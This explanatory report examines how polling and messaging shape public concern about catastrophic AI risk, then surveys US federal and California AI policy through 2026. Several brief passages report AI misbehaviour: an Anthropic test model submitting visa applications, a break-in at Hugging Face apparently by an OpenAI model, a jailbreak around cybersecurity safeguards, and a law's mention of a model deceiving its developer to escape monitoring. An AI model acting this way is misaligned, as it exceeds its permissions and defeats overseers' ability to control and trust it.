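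Support for AI oversight can depend on how a poll asks about it. In Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), 76% of adults said AI companies should have to prove their systems are safe before releasing them. When asked to choose between more oversight with slower progress and faster progress with less oversight, 54% chose oversight and 23% were unsure. At least 22% of adults therefore wanted proof of safety but didn't choose oversight when it meant slower progress. Mentioning slower progress doesn't always have this effect. Quinnipiac's question about independent safety standards included the words "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were still in favour. The difference seems to be that Quinnipiac asked people to support or oppose one proposal, while Demand Progress made them choose between oversight and faster progress.

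The text before a question can also influence people's answers. Respondents to a University of Maryland (2025) questionnaire were told that AI has brought new capacities, but also that there was concern it "might unintentionally cause harm or be misused" and that there had been calls to regulate it. They were then asked what they thought of regulating it. This summary of the debate is fair, but someone who had never considered the matter would learn from it which answer was expected.

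Survey answers that combine several concerns make it especially hard to measure concern about catastrophic risk. In Navigator's October survey, 44% put "safety and security" among their top two concerns about AI, more than chose any other option. The option covered cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity. A scam victim and a researcher who expects extinction would both have chosen it, and there are far more scam victims than such researchers.

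The list of options in a poll also limits which issues people can choose as most important. Marquette's July list did not include AI, so no one could choose it, even though the same poll found that people think AI will be bad for society. Marquette added the SAVE America Act, a voting bill, to the list that month, and 9% chose it as the issue that mattered most to them.

Finally, advocacy groups ran or commissioned many of these polls. Demand Progress campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) comes from the AI Policy Institute, which argues for regulation, and Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which wants to halt work on superintelligence. AIPI's report does set out the case against early rules as well as the case for them, and the finding that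 majorities support regulation doesn't depend on the campaigners' work, because many independent polls show the same. Quinnipiac, which has no stake in the matter, found even larger majorities for safety standards than Demand Progress did. The bigger risk is that a campaign group can ask ten questions and publicise only the three results it likes, so it is worth checking the questionnaire when only one campaign group has found a striking figure.

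## Whether warnings of catastrophe drive people away

Polls record what people already think about AI. To find out whether a warning would make Denise read on or put her phone away, researchers have to give people warnings and observe what they do. Suppose a researcher offers her a free two-minute article on how AI could cause a catastrophe. If fear keeps her away from the subject, she should turn it down, and a more alarming headline should put her off further. If the danger merely feels distant, she should be indifferent until the article gives her something to picture, such as a hospital whose staff can no longer control its computers. If she feels powerless, she should become more interested when the headline mentions something useful she could do. If she isn't avoiding the subject at all, she should treat the article like any other two-minute read on a subject she ranks sixth or seventh.

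| Explanation | More alarming headline | Concrete example | Remedy attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | More people refuse | More people refuse | Little change |
| Distance | Little change | More people accept | Little change |
| Powerlessness | Little change | Little change | More people accept |
| No avoidance | Little change | Little change | Little change |

A person may fit more than one row. In the investor model applied to Denise earlier, she avoided the news out of fear only because she also thought she could do nothing about what she feared. The best-known theory of frightening messages similarly combines fear and powerlessness.

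### Fear with and without a remedy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat, such as the photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why some fear appeals work and others don't. In her model, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to reach them. If it seems trivial or remote, they lose interest. If it seems serious, they become afraid and then judge their efficacy, meaning what they can do about it. People who think they can deal with the danger try to do so, which Witte called danger control. Those who think they can't try to get rid of the fear instead, by denying the threat, changing the subject or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them. She called this fear control.

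A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung next to the phone number of a free course on quitting may call the number. If there is no number and he has already failed to quit three times, he may dismiss the warning by reminding himself that his grandfather smoked until he was ninety.

Warnings of extinction from AI look like the model's worst case. The threat is as severe as any could be, and the usual remedy is an agreement between governments, which Denise has no power to make. The model therefore predicts that such warnings will make her defensive, and that more frightening ones will make her less likely to act.

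The evidence for that last prediction is weak. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and her co-authors pooled 248 samples, mostly from health studies, with more than 27,000 participants in total. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, which means the average person who saw one moved further than about 61% of the comparison group. Messages that told people how to protect themselves worked better, but messages without that advice still helped a little. The researchers looked for conditions under which fear appeals backfire and found none.

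In a 2013 review, Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok included only experiments that varied both the threat and the efficacy and then measured what people did. In the handful that qualified, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. The two reviews disagree about whether fear without a remedy helps slightly or does nothing, but both found that fear works better with a remedy.

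Neither review shows whether people avoid frightening messages. Experimenters normally give the message to participants who have agreed to read it and often expect payment, so even people who would have skipped it at home read it. The finding that fear appeals don't backfire therefore applies only to people who have read one. The remedies also differ, because a person can get vaccinated alone but can't prevent an AI catastrophe alone.

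The closest test of the model with AI is a master's project at Oxford. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna describes dividing 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article about catastrophic risk from AI. One article covered only the risks, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

The frightening article raised readers' estimates of the risk more than the others did, although it offered no remedy and so, on Witte's model, should have produced the most denial. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it extremely low was a third of the control group's. Readers of the frightening article and of the hopeful one both expressed slightly stronger intentions than the control group to look for more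 information and to start a conversation about the risks in the next six months.

Believing that action would work mattered more for people's views on policy. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator. The hopeful one increased it slightly more than the others, though the difference could be due to chance. Johanna attributes the difference partly to readers who finished the article thinking that regulation would work. The frightening article was the most persuasive in favor of a six-month pause in AI development.

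She warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also had only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the articles may explain the results. And she measured intentions, which can be a poor guide to behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes two experiments in which 14,779 people talked to chatbots that tried to persuade them. The chatbots changed attitudes and got people to sign real petitions and give money to charity. But there was no sign that success at changing attitudes went with success at changing behaviour.

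### Picking the best and worst of 18 messages

Campaigners arguing against talk of extinction most often cite a study by Trippenbach and colleagues. In October 2025, the researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times.

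Jobs was the top theme, followed by children, and the three messages about children were the most consistent. Existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

This method, best-worst choice, is a version of maxdiff, which Blue Rose Research used to rank 40 issues. It stops people from giving every message high marks, but it measures only how messages compare, so one of the six themes has to come last even if all six are persuasive. For example, a message about jobs might get 30 people in a hundred to write to Congress, and one about extinction might get 25. If most people found the jobs message a little stronger, the extinction message would lose nearly every comparison and finish far behind. It would finish just as far behind if the figures were 3 and 0.

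Best-worst choice also can't detect avoidance, because participants have no way to refuse a message. Someone who picks the extinction message as the least compelling may find it terrifying, silly, vague or merely weaker than the one about children, and the recorded answer is the same in each case.

One result counts against fear as the explanation. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they scored moderately well, above messages about inequality and mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that worries about global security raised these messages' scores. If so, people respond to warnings of mass death when the weapons are familiar, as the distance account predicts.

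With only three messages per theme, a single bad one can also lower the theme's score a lot. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero, meaning people picked the other two as best about as often as worst. A different message about extinction might have scored better or worse than the three tested. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only a few messages and had no direct experimental evidence that their psychological explanations apply to AI.

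Extinction also ranked last in a British trial in March 2026. The research group Social Change Lab tested arguments about 11 harms from AI on 3,467 adults, according to ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, gives some of the scores on the trial's index of willingness to act: environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The trial also measured behaviour, and by the end more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

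The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the researchers rescaled the index. If so, extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that it was a seventh as effective as the environment. The researchers may also have a conflict of interest. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, which sets out the plan for the research, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among Social Change Lab's funders. That fund has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. But the researchers registered their plans in advance, which limits how far they could have steered the result.

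Anger predicted action in the trial, but fear and the other emotions measured did not. People can be angry about a data centre because a particular company wants to build it and a particular council can block it, whereas extinction by a future machine has no obvious culprit yet. The researchers did not assign people to be angry, though, so those who got angry may have been more likely to sign petitions anyway.

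In two tests, run in different countries with different methods, extinction was the weakest of the messages tried. This can help a campaigner who has room for only one message, but it doesn't show that warnings of extinction drive people away.

### What happens to people's beliefs

If warnings of catastrophe make people defensive, people who read them should come to think catastrophe less likely, or at least no more likely. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total. They were testing critics' complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation, but the experiments also bear on this prediction.

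Three groups of participants each saw five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms and the third about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines.

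| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

*Statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

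If warnings of catastrophe distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms would fall. They fell only in Study 2, where the drop narrowly missed significance after correction, and it did not recur in the larger Study 3. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, enough for chance alone to produce three or four "significant" results at the usual 5% level. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks from describing AI in human terms, accepts that these results are evidence against distraction in individuals, but points out that talk of extinction could still affect which research gets funding and what regulators work on.

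The top row of the table shows that headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The shift is small, but denial would have moved the ratings in the opposite direction. Participants also rated the impact of existential harm, if it happened, about the same as the impact of immediate harm. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are secretly terrified. It looks more like the numbness to large numbers that Paul Slovic described.

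A longer and blunter warning had a similar effect at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes and took questions. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

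The rise in the median makes the change look larger than it was. Participants chose among seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up. The mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 raised their answer and 6 lowered it. Newcomers moved most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their answer and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their answer, and two lowered it.

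So a title that Trippenbach and colleagues expected most people to dismiss did not drive this audience away. But these people had chosen to attend a talk about how everyone might die, and their median estimate beforehand was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, which had no comparison group. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and they would include anyone who left because they found the talk unbearable, as well as anyone who left for unrelated reasons.

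Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* also provides some direct evidence on why people reject the extinction warning. Among the 26% of Americans who disagreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, the most common reason was that other problems mattered more. About 36% of them mentioned this, often citing climate change. Frightened people might give a more respectable reason than fear, but people trying to avoid bad news would probably not bring up climate change.

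### Bringing the danger closer

The distance account predicts that people will engage once a danger feels close. Two recent experiments made a danger feel close, though neither concerned AI risk, and their results are a reason to doubt that vividness is enough to make people engage.

In *The As-If Machine* (2026), some participants received a personalized, AI-generated scenario about a policy that seemed remote from their lives. In the study on American science funding, people who received the scenario rated the policy's effects on them at 7.6 out of 9, compared with 5.7 in a placebo group. On a combined measure, the policy felt 0.8 standard deviations closer to them than to the placebo group, a large effect. Their attitudes to science funding differed from the placebo group's by only 0.09 standard deviations.

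Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-generated letter from the future. Some of the letters were written as if by the parent's own future child. The letters made parents feel more for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or donations to an environmental charity.

A person can evidently feel that a problem is close and still not know what to do about it, or already have a view on it. Emotion can still help. Muser Press' *Emotional climate messages motivate more action* (2026) reports a University of Geneva meta-analysis in which emotional messages did better. But the letters failed, which suggests that a story about Denise's nephew fighting a rogue payroll system would change her feelings more reliably than her behaviour.

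### Nuclear war

People have faced warnings of human extinction before. In 1987 the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed research on how ordinary Americans reacted to the possibility of nuclear war. Most thought it unlikely in the near future but expected to die if it happened. They pictured ruined buildings more than suffering people. Most supported a freeze on nuclear weapons. Yet the typical person seldom worried about nuclear war and did nothing to prevent it.

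Fiske's review gives little reason to think this calm hid terror, though some psychiatrists took it as evidence of denial. People had other things to think about and doubted that they could make a difference. Activists had more concrete images of nuclear war, thought about it more often and had more faith in political action. These differences fit both distance and powerlessness as reasons for disengaging. They don't show whether such thoughts and beliefs lead to activism or result from it, because someone who joins a campaign will hear vivid descriptions of nuclear war and meet people who believe they can stop it.

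On 20 November 1983 the television network ABC showed *The Day After*, a film in which nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City and survivors die slowly of radiation sickness. About 100 million people, more than four in ten Americans, watched the free broadcast. The network had advertised the film for weeks and warned that it could upset viewers, so they knew what it was about and could have watched something else.

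This drama may be the largest offer of free information about extinction ever made, and enormous numbers of people watched it. That is strong evidence against the idea that people can't bear to face the subject. Still, many watched because everyone else was watching, and a drama is easier to sit through than a report.

Researchers disagreed about what the film achieved. Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak found that it made viewers think about nuclear war more and increased their intention to do something about it. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman compared opinions before and after the broadcast and found little change in views on defence policy, as did William Adams and his co-authors. Viewers who already thought nuclear war would be terrible and favoured a freeze had little reason to change their minds. But no study found that the film drove large numbers of people into denial.

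The movement against nuclear weapons was also well under way before the film. In June 1982 about a million people marched in New York, many of them for the freeze. The freeze gave people a remedy they could describe in one sentence, vote for in local referendums and demand from the American and Soviet governments. Campaigners against AI risk have a much less settled demand, and AI has so far caused no disaster comparable to Hiroshima.

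### What to say first

Campaigners who want to reduce the risk of extinction disagree about whether to mention extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest beginning with jobs, children and relationships. They argue that people who organise around these issues create demand for policies that also apply to catastrophic risks. Anger about chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this with the environmental movement, which brought together people who cared about air quality, wildlife or energy but had little else in common.

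*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a British precedent. After the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful posts that Instagram showed her, her father's campaign initially focused on children and social media. It contributed to the Online Safety Act, which gave a regulator broad and expandable powers over online platforms.

The essay's comparison of protests is less convincing. It compares the roughly 300 people who joined PauseAI's largest march, in London in February 2026, with more than 1,800 signatures on a petition that stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, but signing a petition takes far less time than marching. The essay also cites a fall in concern about loss of control from 67% to 36% in two years, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues describe that concern as steady at around 60%. The fall may come from comparing answers to different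 questions.

The case for stating the extinction risk plainly is that if companies may build systems nobody can control, governments must limit those systems, and a campaign about water or electricity may win without achieving that. Residents of Zeewolde in the Netherlands stopped a Meta data centre in 2022, and the Dutch government then confined the largest data centres to two sites. But Meta could still build elsewhere and train any system it liked. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that campaigns on everyday harms could stall at measures such as parental controls.

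Honesty matters too. If a campaigner fears extinction but talks only about electricity bills, people may trust her as little as they trust the heads of AI companies if they later learn why she took up the cause.

Advocates of plain speech can also point out that the public doesn't seem hard to convince. The forum post *AI scares and changing public beliefs* says ordinary people are surprisingly easy to persuade that AI could threaten humanity, and experts much harder. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* found in five studies in the United States and China that people already consider preventing extinction a priority that deserves far more resources. And since the existential headlines did not reduce concern about present harms, campaigners may not have to choose between warning of extinction and addressing those harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes that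 argument in general terms.

Even the entrepreneur's essay credits the campaign group ControlAI, which took the extinction message to British parliamentarians and persuaded more than a hundred of them to publicly back safety measures. The message may persuade politicians in meetings even though it fails on leaflets, because they have time to ask questions and the power to act afterwards.

Much of the disagreement depends on how many of the supporters each message attracts go on to demand limits on the most powerful AI, which nobody has measured. Suppose the same budget brings in 100 supporters with a message about electricity bills and 20 with one about extinction, and all 20 go on to demand those limits. The message about bills then produces more people demanding limits only if more than 20 of its 100 supporters do the same. Tests that stop at the first signature don't measure how many would.

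Some campaigners may not need to choose between talking about current problems and warning of future catastrophe. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which focus group members turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story worked with men and women, liberal and conservative. It began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the break-in at Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophe. Focus groups are small, and dial reactions are weak evidence of how people will vote, but the finding suggests that people will listen to talk of catastrophe when it follows from something they already know about.

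Either side can still lose its audience by sounding too certain. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* warns that a listener who hears a 99% chance of doom without the assumptions behind it will think the speaker is crazy. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm. The evidence on efficacy supports that advice, because when nobody can prevent a disaster, people can only manage their fear.

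### The experiment that is missing

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that offers people free information about AI risk and records who declines it. Researchers have instead assigned the reading. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), for example, gave one group a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe risks from AI. Johanna came closer by asking people whether they intended to look for information, but she did not then offer them any.

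A simple experiment could test whether alarming warnings drive people away. Researchers could tell participants that they have two minutes to fill and can read either a short article about AI risk or a dull one of the same length. Participants could not save time by avoiding the AI article, which would remove the main reason for rational ignorance. Researchers would randomly give the AI article a calm or alarming headline, with or without a promise that the article describes something the reader can do. Another group would choose between the dull article and one on a different alarming subject, such as a pandemic, to show whether any avoidance is specific to AI. A quiz beforehand would separate people who have never heard of the danger from those who have.

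If alarming headlines made more people choose the dull article, that would be the first direct evidence that fear drives people away from AI risk. If this happened only when the headline offered no remedy, the result would support Witte's model, and campaigners would know to include a remedy in their warnings. If the headlines made no difference and people chose the AI article about as often as the one on pandemics, the claim that people avoid the subject of AI risk would be hard to defend.

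The study would also be inexpensive. Researchers need about 390 people per group, or roughly 1,550 for the four headlines, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 40% to 50%. They need about twice as many to test whether a remedy cancels a rise of that size. Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit around 1,600 participants, according to Manifund. At that price, the larger version would cost about $26,000, plus a little more for the pandemic group.

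## What governments have done since 2023

Since 2023, governments have produced plenty of statements and voluntary arrangements on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), but a handful of laws and very little enforcement. Announcements of these measures can look alike in the news, but the measures differ greatly in force. A ministerial statement obliges nobody to do anything, and companies can leave a voluntary arrangement. A law is binding, and officials can enforce it with an order or a fine.

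### Washington from 2023 to 2025

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the Biden administration that they would test their models before release, guard them against theft and develop ways to mark AI-made content. Eight more joined them that September. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (White House, 2023) called the promises "an important bridge to government action". Apple became the sixteenth company to join the following summer, according to *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (White House, 2024).

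On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Most of it told federal agencies to write guidance and study harms, including discrimination and lost jobs, and the AGORA database of AI policies lists it as applying mainly to the government rather than to companies (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*). But Biden also used a Korean War law on defence production to require any company training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to tell the government about the training, the security around the model and the results of safety tests. The order didn't require the model to pass those tests. No model known at the time had been trained with that many operations.

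President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished the regulation that would have made the reports routine. Three days later he signed a replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". A House Science Committee hearing paper (2026) cites it as the start of his AI policy. An action plan followed in July, which *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes as a blueprint for faster innovation with less federal scrutiny. The government kept its small AI testing institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and companies still let it test models by agreement.

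Congress did pass one law that addresses a common fear, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI fakes, and since May 2026 websites have had to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. It wouldn't have helped Denise with the faked video of a senator, because that video wasn't intimate.

### The attempt to stop the states

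Because there was little federal law on AI, states wrote their own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Overriding state law with federal law in this way is called preemption. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department team to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his officials found too burdensome. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so those laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. In 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them without creating a new regulator. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* lists the proposal as not enacted.

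The original ban would have blocked many state laws on everyday harms as well as the few on catastrophe, and Congress had not written replacements for most of them.

### A voluntary order and a forced withdrawal

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). The order describes the framework as voluntary and disclaims any licensing. A writer for the law journal Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have gone further because he invoked no statute allowing him to require permits, and that the courts would have stopped him.

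Within days, though, on 12 June, his Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the result as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the version open to the public. Anthropic took both models off the market and restored them on 1 July. Officials feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and according to Garekar they used export law because the United States had no safety law for AI.

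Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision entirely arbitrary. The decision apparently came after Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. There was no formal test beforehand and no agreed threshold for what was too dangerous. Customers were already using the models. The administration was also already feuding with Anthropic, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it acted out of concern for safety.

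Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American companies and let Chinese ones take the market. Critics on the other side objected to the oversight being informal and secret, not to oversight itself. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

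That seems right for the largest American companies. A developer that has watched the government pull a rival's product will hesitate to decline an invitation. But the arrangement has no published rules for companies to follow or citizens to check. In October, Conner still could not establish which models it covers or who has seen it (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, is suing for the documents (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). One known gap is open models, which anyone can download and run. The framework does not cover them, including advanced Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

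The June order addresses public concern about hacking. It does nothing about jobs, electricity prices or children's use of chatbots. Someone worried about loss of control can't tell whether the government's testers look for that risk.

### The slowdown that Trump refused

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He asked the leading companies to accept outside scrutiny too, and said one company slowing down alone would not be enough. He also wanted democratic governments to agree on safety standards and to negotiate with authoritarian ones, including China's.

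Amodei's most concrete proposal was to give outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops so that they could watch a developer's safety work from the inside. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to this, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety requirements a few days before the essay appeared. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis supported Amodei, and Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated that they agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed the proposal, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, has dismissed the risks as overblown.

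Trump rejected the proposal within days. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, and he wrote that the only safeguard the country needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". His former AI adviser David Sacks was suspicious for nearly the opposite reason. He said the proposal looked like regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from newer rivals.

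Sacks had a better point when he said that a company frightened by its own unreleased model can hold it back without anyone's permission. That is true of a single dangerous model, but it doesn't address Amodei's argument that if one company pauses, the others carry on.

Seventeen days after the essay, Trump got six companies to sign a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. (Trump had ordered the government that day to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI".) The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, as Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026) calls it voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants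 Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amodei signed but said it was only "a start". The accord includes a version of the outside scrutiny he had asked for, but no slowdown, and it refers only vaguely to future laws.

In October 2026 Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force told companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour by their models, which Semafor's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) describes as a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power over AI developers. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force adopted its charter on 15 October, as Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). This started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, which ends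 in mid-February 2027. At its meeting, the force commissioned a report on AI risk and discussed no new laws or rules, according to The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). One of its vice chairs is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and hacks.

In early December the six companies each agreed to form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

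The deadlines are in an odd order, with auditors due a month before the standards they might check against. Companies also hire auditors for their accounts, but the law defines honest accounting, whereas under the accord each company will write its own rules. Even so, this is the most direct federal response so far to the fear of losing control of AI. The leaders of the task force have said they will not tolerate late reports, and after June companies have some reason to believe them. The accord does not address the complaint that AI is developing too fast.

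### Three bills in Congress

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, John Kennedy proposed a kill switch, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. No vote was scheduled on any of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders to hold a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

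Three later proposals go further, and each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table is based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy |
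| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government can block a model, but sets no binding safety standards | Developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model | Model must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block it |
| Stage in December 2026 | Bill | Bill | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer |

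The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that addresses the pace of development. Under it, CAISI could make a company limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and keep people meaningfully involved, which would in effect let the agency forbid fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If that had been law in the summer, Hugging Face would have had a much simpler case against OpenAI.

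The commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost as soon as the act passed, but most of the act's measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, after the period Amodei warned about, which runs from March to September 2027.

The sponsors have also changed their approach to state laws. The original FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026 with Trahan among the cosponsors, was meant to set uniform national standards and avoid "a patchwork of state regulations", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revision and the other two bills would leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues describe all three bills as concerning dangerous models, so they would do little for voters worried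 about layoffs or electricity costs.

### California and New York

On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, the strictest American AI bill to pass a legislature. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down completely and pay for yearly outside audits. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Newsom argued that because the bill covered models based on their size and cost, it could miss small models used in dangerous settings and burden large ones used for harmless purposes.

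Exactly a year later he signed a milder successor, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and puts its main duties on companies with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks (broadly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident). They must also publish a report on each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and not retaliate against employees who report safety concerns.

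The state can fine a company for breaking its own plan or lying about it, but not for writing a weak plan. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company with those duties. Loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring may count even if nobody is hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it under this law.

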